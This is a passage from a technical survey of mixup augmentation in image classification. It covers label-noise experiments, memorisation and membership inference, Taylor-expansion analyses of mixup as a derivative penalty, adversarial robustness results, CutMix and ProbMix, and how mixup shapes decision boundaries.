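| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 17.0 → 35.1 | 15.6 → 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 68.2 → 82.5 | 43.1 → 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise between similar classes | 12.7 → 19.5 | 10.7 → 18.1 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, about 40% wrong | 22.8 → 37.6 | 17.6 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels, about 40% wrong | 53.7 → 57.9 | 48.6 → 49.8 |
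| Clothing1M, about 38% wrong | 37.9 → 41.5 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

Mixup lowered the final error in every row, though never by more than about 8 points. (The introduction to *SelectMix* states that mixup lowers accuracy by 12 points at 40 per cent random noise, but the results contradict this.) The gain was smallest for confusions between similar classes, as one would expect if mixup mainly suppresses isolated labels. But the gain was no smaller for human labels than for random ones, so realistic mistakes don't always remove the benefit.

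In the four CIFAR-10 rows, though, mixup's error rose by 7 to 35 points after its best epoch. Liu and colleagues found α = 1 best for their own method, SelectMix, and may have used that value for plain mixup too, which would help explain why mixup reduced the harm from random labels so much less than in the original experiment. SelectMix blends only images whose labels look doubtful, pairing each with an image from the class it more probably belongs to. At least in this variant, stronger blending prevented most of the late decline in accuracy. On the human CIFAR-10 labels with 40 per cent mistakes, accuracy fell by 9.7 points between the best epoch and the end of training with weak blending (α = 0.1), but by only 0.3 points with stronger blending (α = 1).

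In the same experiments, mixup did great harm on MNIST with 80 per cent random labels, where ERM ended at 97.6 per cent accuracy and mixup at 32.7. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the final accuracies were 82.5 and 53.0 per cent. Yet at their best epochs, mixup and ERM were within 2 points of each other on both datasets. ERM's high final accuracy on MNIST is surprising, because a ResNet-18 that classifies MNIST almost perfectly after training on mostly false labels has memorised very little, although the same architecture memorised heavily on CIFAR-10. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is hard to tell whether mixup encouraged memorisation here or something in the training kept only ERM from memorising.

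Web searches produce another kind of wrong label, because the picture may belong to none of the dataset's classes. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected images from Google searches, had people check the labels, and used the mislabelled ones to replace a chosen share of the images in Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). For comparison, they also made versions with random wrong labels. They tuned every method separately at each of ten noise levels, from 0 to 80 per cent, and averaged the best accuracies.

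For networks trained from scratch, mixup raised this average on Stanford Cars by 10.4 points with random labels and 4.8 points with web mistakes. On Mini-ImageNet the gains were 2.4 and 1.1 points, so on both datasets the benefit was about half as large for web mistakes. For networks already trained on ImageNet, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.1. These figures use the best accuracy reached during training, so they leave out any harm from later memorisation. But Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary networks lost less accuracy late in training with web mistakes than with random labels, so mixup had less of this harm to prevent.

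Recent work on noisy labels mostly develops ways to identify or correct wrong labels. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, a dataset of images from web searches, DivideMix classifies 77.3 per cent of test images correctly, and the newer methods that *XMix* (2026) lists reach up to 81.6 per cent.

### What the predicted class can miss

Training error on random labels counts a label as memorised only if the network predicts it. But a network could store enough information to recognise a particular training image and still predict the class the image resembles.

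*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured this information directly. Each training image had its correct class and also a random label that stayed fixed throughout training. A second output layer was trained to predict the random label from the network's final features. Training on the random labels adjusted only this layer, so it did not teach the rest of the network to tell images apart. The layer can therefore succeed only if the features distinguish individual images. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 possible random labels, the layer predicted every training image's random label when the network was sufficiently wide and trained without mixup.

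With mixup, the researchers blended the images, the classes and the random labels, and measured accuracy on unblended training images. Larger values of α lowered the accuracy on random labels, but substantial memorisation remained even at α = 10. The extra layer also had to learn from blends, so part of the decline may be due to its harder task rather than a loss of information in the features. Mixup networks thus seem to retain much of the information they would need to memorise labels. This fits the late rise in test error, because a network whose features already distinguish individual images needs to learn less to fit their wrong labels.

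Another test of memorisation is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, and that difference gives the attacker a clue. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) found that vulnerability is directly related to the gap between training and test accuracy. It proposed a defence that combines mixup with a way of making the network about equally confident on training examples and new ones. According to *MIST* (2023), that work showed that mixup can narrow the accuracy gap and so make attacks harder for someone who sees only the network's outputs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaMixup*, report that adjusting the blending during training significantly reduces the risk across several datasets. (Their method is unrelated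 to the AdaMixUp of Guo and colleagues.)

A failed attack doesn't prove that the network has forgotten the example. Training on blended labels discourages confident predictions, so an attack that looks for high confidence may fail even though the information is still there. Experiments with other kinds of augmentation show how an adapted attack can recover it. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a set of altered copies of each example instead of a single copy. Against some networks trained with augmentation, this attack succeeded more often than earlier attacks had against networks trained without it. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), training on shifted images improved generalisation but made the network more vulnerable to an attack that used shifted copies.

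*Membership-Doctor* (2022), a comparison of nine attacks and six defences, rates augmentation as a good defence but confirms that attacks do better when they take it into account. On a mixup network, such an attack would test the suspected training image in blends with other images. Evidence that mixup protects against simpler attacks doesn't show whether it would withstand this one.

### When an isolated label is worth fitting

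Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model may have to memorise the labels of rare examples. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 of 50,000 training images are each the only one of their kind, and that each kind makes up about one in 50,000 of all images. Together these kinds account for about 4 per cent of all images. A network that doesn't fit their labels has to guess on that 4 per cent from less similar examples. There is no way to tell in advance which isolated images belong to a kind that will appear again, so to do better on the kinds that do, the network also has to fit the images whose kinds don't.

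Fitting an isolated label therefore helps if the label is more likely to be right than the network's best guess from the other examples. With 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's labels randomised, a given label is right 28 per cent of the time, while the mixup network classified 69 per cent of test images correctly. It is then usually better to ignore a label that conflicts with the network's guess. Fitting the label makes more sense for unusual images in a carefully labelled dataset, because their labels are nearly always right and their class is hard to guess.

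In the original experiment, with 20 per cent of labels randomised, mixup failed to fit 2.27 per cent of the real labels, or about 900 images, compared with about 20 for ERM. Zhang and colleagues didn't report which images mixup failed to fit. If many were of rare kinds, mixup would have lost some useful information along with the false labels, though its test error was still much lower than ERM's.

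Feldman's memorisation score would help to find out. It is the probability that a network predicts a training example's label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training without that example. For a random label the second probability is about 0.1, so the experiment with 80 per cent noise implies that randomly labelled examples have an average score of about 0.89 with ERM and 0.05 with mixup. For correctly labelled images, the score has to be measured directly. The standard approximation, as Becker and colleagues explain, is to train hundreds or thousands of networks, each without a random 30 per cent of the data. Scores are public for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but nobody seems to have published any for networks trained with mixup.

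The accuracy of Becker and colleagues' extra layer isn't a substitute for these scores, since the two were almost uncorrelated across CIFAR-100 images (r = 0.08). Feldman's score is high only if the label can't be predicted from the rest of the dataset, so two near-identical images can both have low scores even if the network has memorised them. The extra layer detects memorised images whether or not memorisation was necessary to label them correctly.

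Becker and colleagues also used their extra layer to suppress memorisation, by penalising the network whenever the layer predicted a random label correctly. This raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 per cent. The improvement disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, which made the labels impossible to memorise. The penalty also helped when they added wrong labels. It stopped helping on smaller parts of ImageNet, although networks memorise more on small datasets. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images once the penalty stopped memorisation. These results support Feldman's argument that memorisation matters most where examples are scarce.

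On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy. Part of the drop came from test images that nearly duplicate training images, where memorisation gives an unfair advantage, but accuracy still fell on a version of the dataset without these duplicates. Mixup improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in its original experiments. Those experiments used different networks and training recipes, and mixup suppresses memorisation less completely than the penalty does. But if suppressing memorisation tends to reduce accuracy on this dataset, mixup's gain there probably comes from something else. One theory is that mixup helps networks learn rare features.

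## Mixup rewritten as a penalty on derivatives

Another account treats mixup as a penalty on the network's derivatives. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues suggested in 2017 that mixup penalises gradients along the directions that lead to other training points. In 2020 two groups worked this out with Taylor expansions, which rewrite the mixup loss as an ordinary loss plus terms for the network's slope and curvature. The expansions explain why mixup acts partly like label smoothing, and they lead to bounds on generalisation and on the loss under attack. But they use the network's value and derivatives at only one point per training example, and most blends lie far from those points, so they can't explain what mixup does to spikes elsewhere.

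### Shrunken data with correlated noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, started from a symmetry. Every pair of examples occurs in both orders, and λ is as likely to be 0.3 as 0.7, so the loss stays the same if we always list the larger contributor first. Call its share θ, which lies between ½ and 1. Each blend is then an altered copy of its larger contributor xᵢ, and the average of these copies over θ and the random partner is

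x̂ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ is the mean training input and θ̄ is the mean of θ. The labels shrink towards the mean label ȳ in the same way, to ŷᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ). At α = 1, θ is uniform between ½ and 1, so θ̄ is 3/4 and every example moves a quarter of the way to the mean. The factor is about 0.90 at α = 0.2 and 0.55 at α = 32.

A particular blend differs from this average by some input noise δ and label noise ε, both with mean zero. The mixup loss is therefore exactly the ERM loss on the shrunken examples with this noise added. At α = 1 the input noise has covariance

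(1/48)(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + (1/12)Σ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The first part comes mostly from the varying share of xᵢ, and the second from the choice of partner. The label noise comes from the same two draws, so it is correlated with the input noise. When the noise moves a cat image towards a dog, it also moves the label towards "dog".

The approximation starts with the next step. Take squared loss and a single output, and let r be the error f(x̂ᵢ) − ŷᵢ, g the gradient of f at x̂ᵢ and H its matrix of second derivatives. To second order, the error on a blend is

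r + (g·δ − ε) + ½δᵀHδ.

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in δ and ε and leaves

r² + E[(g·δ − ε)²] + r·E[δᵀHδ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the shrunken example. The second is the average error of a linear rule with slope g that predicts the label noise from the input noise. This error is lowest when g equals J, the slope of a linear regression on the training data that gives example i extra weight. The third term penalises curvature, but only where the network's output differs from its target.

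So this version of mixup pulls the network's slope towards the slope of a linear model. A penalty from input noise alone would pull it towards zero. Carratino and colleagues point out that the difference comes entirely from the correlation between the two kinds of noise. The original ablation experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that this correlation matters. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured a test error of 5.53 per cent for ERM, 5.17 for blending inputs only, and 5.25 at best for label smoothing only. Blending inputs and smoothing labels independently gave 4.98 at best, and mixup gave 4.24.

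With cross-entropy and two classes, the slope penalty is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so confident predictions would nearly eliminate the penalty. The shrunken labels discourage such confidence, which preserves the penalty even on easy examples. The expansion also contains a negative term that grows as p approaches 0 or 1, which makes the approximation less reliable for confident networks.

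### Label smoothing and rescaling at test time

Label smoothing replaces a one-hot label with a mixture of that label and a fixed distribution over the classes. Shrinking the labels towards their mean does the same thing, with 1 − θ̄ as the amount of smoothing. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, this amount is 0.25, so the right class gets 0.775 and every other class 0.025. The original ablation tried only 0.05 to 0.2 for label smoothing on its own. For linear classifiers, Carratino and colleagues proved that smoothing of this kind raises the average entropy of the predictions (their spread over the classes), provided the unsmoothed predictions are on average less spread out than the class frequencies.

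The shrinking also suggests a change at test time. If mixup trains the network on inputs three quarters of the way from the mean, then test images should be moved there too, and the outputs moved back:

prediction = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + f(θ̄x + (1 − θ̄)x̄)/θ̄.

With balanced classes, the correction to the output amounts to dividing the logits by θ̄, which is a case of temperature scaling. People usually choose the temperature on held-out data, but here α determines it. Dividing the logits doesn't exactly undo label smoothing. A network that has matched the smoothed label above gives the right class a probability of 0.775, and dividing its logits by 0.75 raises this to about 0.92 rather than 1. For centred inputs and a ReLU network without bias terms, the two corrections cancel, so rescaling doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

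On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rescaling generally improved the accuracy, test loss and calibration of ResNet-34 networks trained with mixup. It always made ERM networks worse, as expected if the correction is specific to mixup. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5 show where rescaling fails. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, here in percentage points.

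| Test images | Accuracy (%), plain → rescaled | Calibration error, plain → rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 77.66 → 77.80 | 7.1 → 2.8 |
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set | 65.75 → 65.93 | 4.2 → 7.2 |
| ImageNet-C, artificially corrupted images | 47.61 → 47.19 | 7.9 → 11.0 |
| ImageNet-A, unusually hard natural images | 2.25 → 2.29 | 31.6 → 43.2 |

Rescaling improved accuracy on standard images only slightly, by about the size of the uncertainty between runs. It improved calibration on those images a lot, but worsened it on all three other sets. At α = 0.25 it slightly worsened calibration even on standard images. On corrupted CIFAR images it worsened almost every measure, and more so as the corruption got stronger. Carratino and colleagues left this unexplained, noting that their theory covers only test data that resemble the training data. A likely reason is that dividing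 by θ̄ makes the network more confident, which is harmful on unfamiliar images if the network is already overconfident about them.

### Moving the input and keeping the label

The second expansion starts from a different way of writing the same loss. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, observed that cross-entropy is linear in the label. The loss on a blend is therefore

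λ · (loss with label yᵢ) + (1 − λ) · (loss with label yⱼ).

Mixup's loss on a blended example equals the average loss from picking one of the two labels at random, yᵢ with probability λ and yⱼ otherwise. Mixup therefore has the same expected loss as a method that moves an image part of the way towards another random image but keeps its original label.

The distribution of λ has to change, because an image is more likely to supply the label when it makes up more of the blend. If p(λ) is the original density, the new one is λ(p(λ) + p(1 − λ)). At α = 1 this is 2λ, so an image moves a third of the way towards its partner on average. In a quarter of draws it moves more than halfway, so the label belongs to the image that contributes less to the blend.

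Those odd-looking labels seem to be useful. In the original ablation, one network was trained on blended inputs, each with the unblended label of the example that contributed more to it. In expectation, its loss differed from mixup's only in the labels, and its error was 5.17 per cent, compared with 4.24 for mixup.

Adversarial training alters inputs to raise the loss but keeps their labels. Archambault and colleagues see mixup as related, and argue that moving examples away from their original positions stops the network from drawing class boundaries too close to those positions. However, mixup moves an image towards a random partner rather than in the direction that does most harm. Their equivalence also extends beyond labels mixed linearly. They define Untied MixUp, in which the label weight can be any function of λ, and prove that each version corresponds to some scheme that moves inputs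 and keeps labels. Some versions beat ordinary mixup in their experiments.

### The expansion around the original points

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, used the same rewriting and then expanded the loss in a = 1 − λ, the fraction of the way that an image moves. For two classes, let f be the logit, p the predicted probability of class 1, and g and H the first and second derivatives of f, now at the original image xᵢ. Let x′ be the random partner. The mixup loss is then approximately the ordinary loss at xᵢ plus

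1. E[a] · (p − yᵢ) · g·(x̄ − xᵢ)
2. ½E[a²] · p(1 − p) · E[(g·(x′ − xᵢ))²]
3. ½E[a²] · (p − yᵢ) · E[(x′ − xᵢ)ᵀH(x′ − xᵢ)]

averaged over the training set. At α = 1, E[a] is 1/3 and E[a²] is 1/6. In general they are α/(2α + 1) and half of that, so both grow with α, as one would hope.

The first term multiplies the prediction error by the slope towards the mean image. For an example of class 1, it is positive when the logit rises with distance from the mean, so it discourages confidence that grows with that distance, much as label smoothing does. The second term penalises steepness along the directions to other training images. The third penalises curvature along the same directions, and the sign of the curvature it penalises depends on the prediction error.

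Both expansions give penalties that depend on the data, because the differences between training inputs determine how heavily each slope is penalised. Ridge regression instead penalises the squared length of the weight vector, whatever the data. Suppose one pixel has variance 1 across the training set, a second has variance 0.01, and a linear model has a weight of 10 on the second pixel only. The ridge penalty is 100, whereas a penalty weighted by the variance is 1. Mixup therefore only weakly penalises steepness in directions in which the training images hardly vary. The penalty also depends on the data through the factor p(1 − p), which gives more weight to examples for which the network's predictions are uncertain.

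### How far the expansions can be trusted

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small changes, but blending makes large ones. For CIFAR-10 with standardised pixels and α = 1, the root-mean-square length is about 18 for the noise around a shrunken image and about 32 for the move away from an original image, compared with a distance of about 78 between two random images. Weaker blending helps less than it might seem, because although most moves at α = 0.2 are tiny, they add almost nothing to E[a²]. Nearly three quarters of E[a²] comes from moves of more than half the distance to the other image, where there is little reason to expect an expansion around the starting point to be accurate.

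The smallest possible dataset shows what can go wrong. Take two training points at x = 0 and x = 1, with labels 0 and 1, squared loss and α = 1. The mixup loss averages over all four ordered pairs, including the self-pairs. (The version that keeps labels adds a constant of 1/12, which the last column leaves out.)

| Function | Exact mixup loss | Expansion around shrunken points | Expansion around original points |
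|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chord plus a spike of height 1 and half-width 0.1 at the midpoint | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Step from 0 to 1 at the midpoint | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.083 |

The spike doesn't affect either expansion, because both evaluate the function only at points away from it. The same problem applies to ReLU networks in general. Their second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the curvature terms vanish and only the values and slopes at n points remain. A narrow spike adds little to the exact loss, while a spike of any width adds nothing to the approximations if it avoids those points.

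The step is a bigger problem for the second expansion. A step fits both labels and is flat at both training points, so all three penalty terms are zero and the approximation gives it a lower loss than the chord, whereas its exact loss is higher. The first expansion is correct for both functions here, because the shrunken points at 0.125 and 0.875 have shrunken labels that lie on the chord, and J is the slope of the chord.

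Logistic loss causes a related problem. If a ReLU network without bias terms classifies every training point correctly, multiplying its output by larger and larger numbers shrinks the ordinary loss and all the penalty terms in the expansion around the original points to zero. The exact mixup loss grows without limit, and with two equally common classes and α = 1 it can never be below 0.25. The second expansion therefore loses one of mixup's main effects when the network is very confident.

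For smooth functions, the curvature term can become arbitrarily negative, although the true loss is never negative. This happens when a network misses its target slightly and curves strongly in the opposite direction. Carratino and colleagues left this term out when they trained with their approximation because it made training numerically unstable.

Both groups nevertheless found good agreement in their experiments. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with either mixup or their approximation without the curvature term. The two versions had similar training and test curves and made similarly cautious predictions. The group also evaluated the penalty terms on networks trained in other ways. Mixup networks had the smallest penalties but not the smallest loss on the shrunken data, as one would expect from a compromise between the two. A logistic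 model on random features of a two-dimensional dataset, with a fifth of its training labels flipped, behaved similarly.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their version on a standard two-dimensional toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons. They trained logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network with each loss, and the loss curves nearly coincided. But each curve showed only the loss that model was trained on, so the comparison doesn't establish that the two losses produced models with the same outputs between data points.

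These checks show that the approximations can reproduce the course of training for small models. They don't test whether the approximations reproduce mixup's effect on spikes or memorised labels. A direct test would be to train a large network on corrupted labels, with the penalty terms in place of blending, and measure how many wrong labels it fits. Neither paper reports such a test on images.

### A generalisation bound that depends on the rank of the data

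Zhang, Deng and colleagues used their penalty to bound the gap between training and test loss. They first simplified it for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. For centred data the penalty becomes

½ · (average of A″) · E[(1 − λ)²/λ²] · wᵀΣw,

where w is the weight vector and A″ is p(1 − p) for logistic regression and 1 for linear regression. They then considered all models whose penalty stays below some limit. The richness of this class, measured by its Rademacher complexity, is at most a constant times

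√(rank(Σ)/n).

Rademacher complexity is the average correlation that the best function in the class can achieve with random labels of +1 and −1. A bound on it therefore limits both how well such models can memorise random labels and how much worse they do on new data than on the training data. The rank of Σ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. With 50,000 examples, the square root is 0.25 if CIFAR-10 images vary in all 3,072 directions, and 0.045 if they vary in only 100.

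For ridge regression, their technique gives the same bound with the full number of input dimensions in place of the rank. They conclude that mixup adapts to the data's intrinsic dimension, but this compares two upper bounds, and ridge has a better one. A standard argument gives a ridge bound that depends on the average squared length of the inputs, which can also be small when the data vary in few directions. The rank is also a fragile measure, because a direction with almost no variance counts as much as any other, and real images with a little pixel noise usually have full rank.

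The factor E[(1 − λ)²/λ²] is a more serious difficulty. Here λ has the changed distribution from the label-keeping version, which is Beta(α + 1, α), and the expectation works out as

(α + 1)/(α − 1),

which is finite only for α above 1. At α = 1, the setting of the main CIFAR experiments, the factor is infinite, as it is for all the usual ImageNet settings. Above 1 it moves the wrong way, from 3 at α = 2 to 1.06 at α = 32, although stronger blending should mean a stronger penalty. And as α approaches 0, mixup turns into ERM and the penalty ought to disappear.

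The problem comes from a step in the derivation that divides each blend by its own λ, assuming that rescaling the data doesn't affect these models. That is true only if every blend is divided by the same number. In linear regression with α = 2, the formula would shrink the slope to a quarter of its usual value, whereas mixup leaves it unchanged. The complexity bound still holds for the class of functions it describes, but the link between that class and mixup is weak.

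The same paper has a version for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss, where training blends the hidden layer instead of the input. The rank is then that of the hidden representation, and the same factor appears in the penalty.

### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, for logistic loss, their approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under the worst attack of a certain size. Lowering the first therefore keeps the second low. The theorem covers linear classifiers and ReLU networks without bias terms, once they classify all the training data correctly. The size of the attack is at most

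E[1 − λ] · R · (length of the shortest training input),

where R is the smallest value of |cos| over the training set, taken for the angle between an input and the network's gradient at that input.

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the length of an input times |cos| of the angle is its distance from the decision boundary. At α = 1 the theorem therefore covers attacks of at most a third of that distance, which can't change the predicted class of a linear classifier, however it was trained. The bound concerns how much confidence the classifier loses under a small attack, and it doesn't show that mixup pushes the boundary further away.

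In their test on 100 random points in ten dimensions, R rose from 0.0000227 to 0.0611 as a small ReLU network trained. At the final value, the theorem covers attacks of up to 2 per cent of the length of the shortest input. R is the worst case across the points, and for several of them the cosine was above 0.8. They attribute the rise to logistic loss, which keeps pushing outputs up after every training point is classified correctly. This explanation also applies to training without mixup.

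In the original mixup experiments, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested this protection by attacking ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 4 units. A one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. An iterated attack takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. A white-box attack computes these gradients on the target network itself, while a black-box attack computes them on a separate ERM network. The table gives error rates in per cent. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the right class is not among the network's five best guesses.

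| Attack | Top-1 error, ERM → mixup | Top-5 error, ERM → mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 → 75.2 | 63.1 → 49.1 |
| White-box, iterated | 99.9 → 99.6 | 93.4 → 95.8 |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0 → 46.0 | 24.8 → 17.4 |
| Black-box, iterated | 57.3 → 40.9 | 18.1 → 11.8 |

Mixup clearly helps against a one-step attack, but a ten-step attack defeats it almost completely, and by top-5 error the mixup network did slightly worse than ERM under the ten-step attack. This is consistent with a penalty on slopes at the training points. A smaller or less informative gradient at the starting image weakens an attack that uses only that gradient, but an attacker who recomputes the gradient at each step can still find steep places nearby. The weighting by the data's covariance may also contribute, because it barely penalises steepness in directions in which real images hardly vary, and an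 attacker can use those directions.

The black-box results look better, but the attacker designed those images to fool an ERM network, and a network trained in another way may simply have different weaknesses. Zhang, Deng and colleagues likewise expected mixup alone to help mainly against small, single-step attacks. They repeated a one-step test on photographs of house numbers, and mixup again did better than ERM. They left open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would withstand stronger attacks.

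### The same expansion for CutMix

*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) extended the expansion around the original points to any method that combines two images pixel by pixel. Let Mⱼ be the share of pixel j that comes from the first image. In mixup, every Mⱼ equals λ. In CutMix, Mⱼ is 0 inside the pasted patch and 1 outside it, so it equals λ on average.

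The term for the slope towards the mean comes out the same for every such method. The methods differ in the other two terms, which multiply each product of slopes at pixels j and k by

aⱼₖ = E[(1 − Mⱼ)(1 − Mₖ)].

For mixup, this weight is (1 − λ)² for every pair of pixels, however far apart. For CutMix, it is the probability that the patch covers both pixels. With λ = ½, mixup gives every pair a weight of 0.25, while CutMix gives about 0.5 to neighbouring pixels and 0 to pixels too far apart to fit in one patch. CutMix therefore penalises joint sensitivity to nearby pixels more than mixup does, and joint sensitivity to distant pixels less. As expected, the gradients of trained networks had smaller products for nearby pixels after CutMix than after mixup.

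Park and colleagues used this to predict which method suits which images. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, they trained on large crops, in which objects look small and nearby pixels should matter most. CutMix reached 64.4 per cent accuracy and mixup 58.3. With small crops, in which objects look large, mixup led by 67.7 to 67.0. Both results are in the predicted direction, but the second margin is small, and crop size also changes much else about the training images.

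They also designed hybrids of mixup and CutMix with intermediate coefficients. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 75.7 per cent accuracy without blending, 77.8 with mixup, 78.0 with CutMix and 78.1 when training alternated between the two. HMix, a hybrid that pastes a smaller patch and blends the rest of the image, reached 78.4, a modest gain over alternating.

The expansion is even harder to justify for CutMix than for mixup, because CutMix replaces some pixels completely. Park and colleagues checked it by training logistic regression on the half-moons, where an "image" has two pixels, and found close agreement for both methods. They also proved that a suitable random mask can produce almost any pattern of coefficients, if its values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The theory thus permits many penalties, and the best one for a given dataset has to be found by experiment.

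### Blending predictions instead of inputs

*Mixup Regularization*, a newer paper, proposes ProbMix, which blends the network's predictions instead of its inputs. It runs the network on the two original inputs, raises the first predicted distribution to the power λ and the second to the power 1 − λ, multiplies them and rescales the result to sum to 1. The paper proves that, for a classifier, this is the same as blending the logits. The loss compares the combined prediction with the two labels, weighted by λ and 1 − λ as in mixup.

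If the logits are a linear function of the input, ProbMix and mixup have the same loss, because the logits of a blend are then the blend of the logits. For any other network, the losses differ according to how far the network departs from linearity along the segment between the two inputs. ProbMix never evaluates the network on a blend, so a spike in the network's output between two training points does not increase the loss, just as in ERM.

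ProbMix still discourages overconfidence. With two classes, uniform λ and pairs of opposite class, if the network is equally confident about both images, the ProbMix loss is lowest when that confidence is about 93 per cent. Pairs from the same class push this figure higher. Some of mixup's effect on confidence is therefore available without constraining the network between training points.

The paper also describes a version that blends at a hidden layer, where each input produces a probability distribution over representations instead of a single representation. On tabular data and time series, the paper reports calibration at least as good as that of existing mixup variants. Comparing ProbMix and mixup on images with corrupted labels would be informative about memorisation, because both methods blend labels in the same proportions but only mixup trains the network on the region between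 the images.

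## How mixing changes decision boundaries and confidence

Mixup doesn't change a linear model fitted by least squares. In classification, it keeps the network's confidence from growing without limit, which can also move the decision boundary. In small experiments, mixup produced curved boundaries where ordinary training (ERM) produced nearly straight ones. Lower confidence makes many networks better calibrated, but strong blending makes them underconfident. An ERM network with a simple correction after training may be better calibrated than a mixup network.

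### Linear models that mixup leaves unchanged

Take a linear model with an intercept, f(x) = w·x + b, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be its residual on example i. The model and the labels both blend linearly, so the residual on a blend is the same blend of the two residuals. Its square is

λ²rᵢ² + (1 − λ)²rⱼ² + 2λ(1 − λ)rᵢrⱼ.

At α = 1, λ² and (1 − λ)² each average 1/3, and λ(1 − λ) averages 1/6. Averaged over all pairs, the mixup loss is therefore

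⅔ · (mean squared residual) + ⅓ · (squared mean residual).

ERM minimises the mean squared residual. At its solution the mean residual is zero, since otherwise changing b would lower the loss. The ERM solution therefore minimises both terms, so mixup has the same solution. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* proves this for every α, which changes only the two fractions.

Without an intercept, linear regression can give different fits under mixup and ERM. If we fit y = wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 0), ERM gives w = 0.20 and mixup gives 0.24. With an intercept, a wrong label has exactly as much influence under mixup as under ERM. Mixup can still strengthen another regulariser, because it shrinks the data term but not the penalty. At α = 1, a ridge penalty acts as if it were 1.5 times as large.

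Chidambaram and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for linear classifiers without an intercept, trained on n examples with standard Gaussian inputs in more than 10n ln n + n − 1 dimensions. With probability at least 1 − 2/n, mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ finds the same direction as ERM trained by gradient descent.

The two methods get there differently. Under ERM the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In so many dimensions, that boundary is usually equally far from every example. Under mixup, if the classes are the same size, all examples have interchangeable roles in a convex loss. Its minimum therefore gives every example of one class the same score k and every example of the other class −k. Only one combination of the training inputs does that, and it points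 in the maximum-margin direction. (The theorem doesn't list equal class sizes as a condition, but it needs them. Pairs within a larger class are more common and push that class's scores higher.)

Even here, the two classifiers differ in confidence. Under ERM, k grows without limit. With mixup at α = 1, the loss is lowest when k is about 3.5, which gives the right class a probability of about 97 per cent on each training example.

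### Where the equivalence breaks

The least-squares proof needs squared loss and a model that is linear in its input. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* shows what happens with cross-entropy, using eight examples. One of the four examples at x = −1 has label 1, as do three of the four at x = 1. The model is logistic regression, which predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(b + wx)) for label 1. ERM matches the label frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4 exactly, with b = 0 and w = log 3, or about 1.10.

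At α = 1, blends of the two inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the average target at u is 1/2 + u/4. A logistic curve can't match this straight line exactly. The ERM curve meets the line at both ends and in the middle, but between those points it lies above the line for positive u and below it for negative u. At u = 0.5, for example, the curve gives 0.634 and the target is 0.625. A slightly smaller slope therefore lowers the mixup loss.

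The optimal slope under mixup is about 1.09, and the predicted probability at x = 1 falls only from 75 to 74.8 per cent. The difference is much larger when the classes don't overlap. If all the labels at −1 are 0 and all those at 1 are 1, ERM has no finite optimal slope, while mixup's is again about 3.5.

### Margins and curved boundaries

In these symmetric examples the boundary stays at x = 0. To find where it lies in general, Chidambaram and colleagues analysed the mixup-optimal function at inputs between the training examples. Suppose an input x lies on one or more segments from class A to other classes, always closer to the A end, and no segment between examples of other classes passes through x. They proved that the function is then continuous at x and predicts A there, because every blended label at x is more than half A.

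An input can meet this condition at a distance from class A of up to half the gap to the nearest other class. When the classes are curved, a straight boundary has to pass closer than that to some examples. However, the theorem covers only inputs on the segments, and a finite number of segments covers no area, even in a plane. The network has to extend the pattern to all other inputs.

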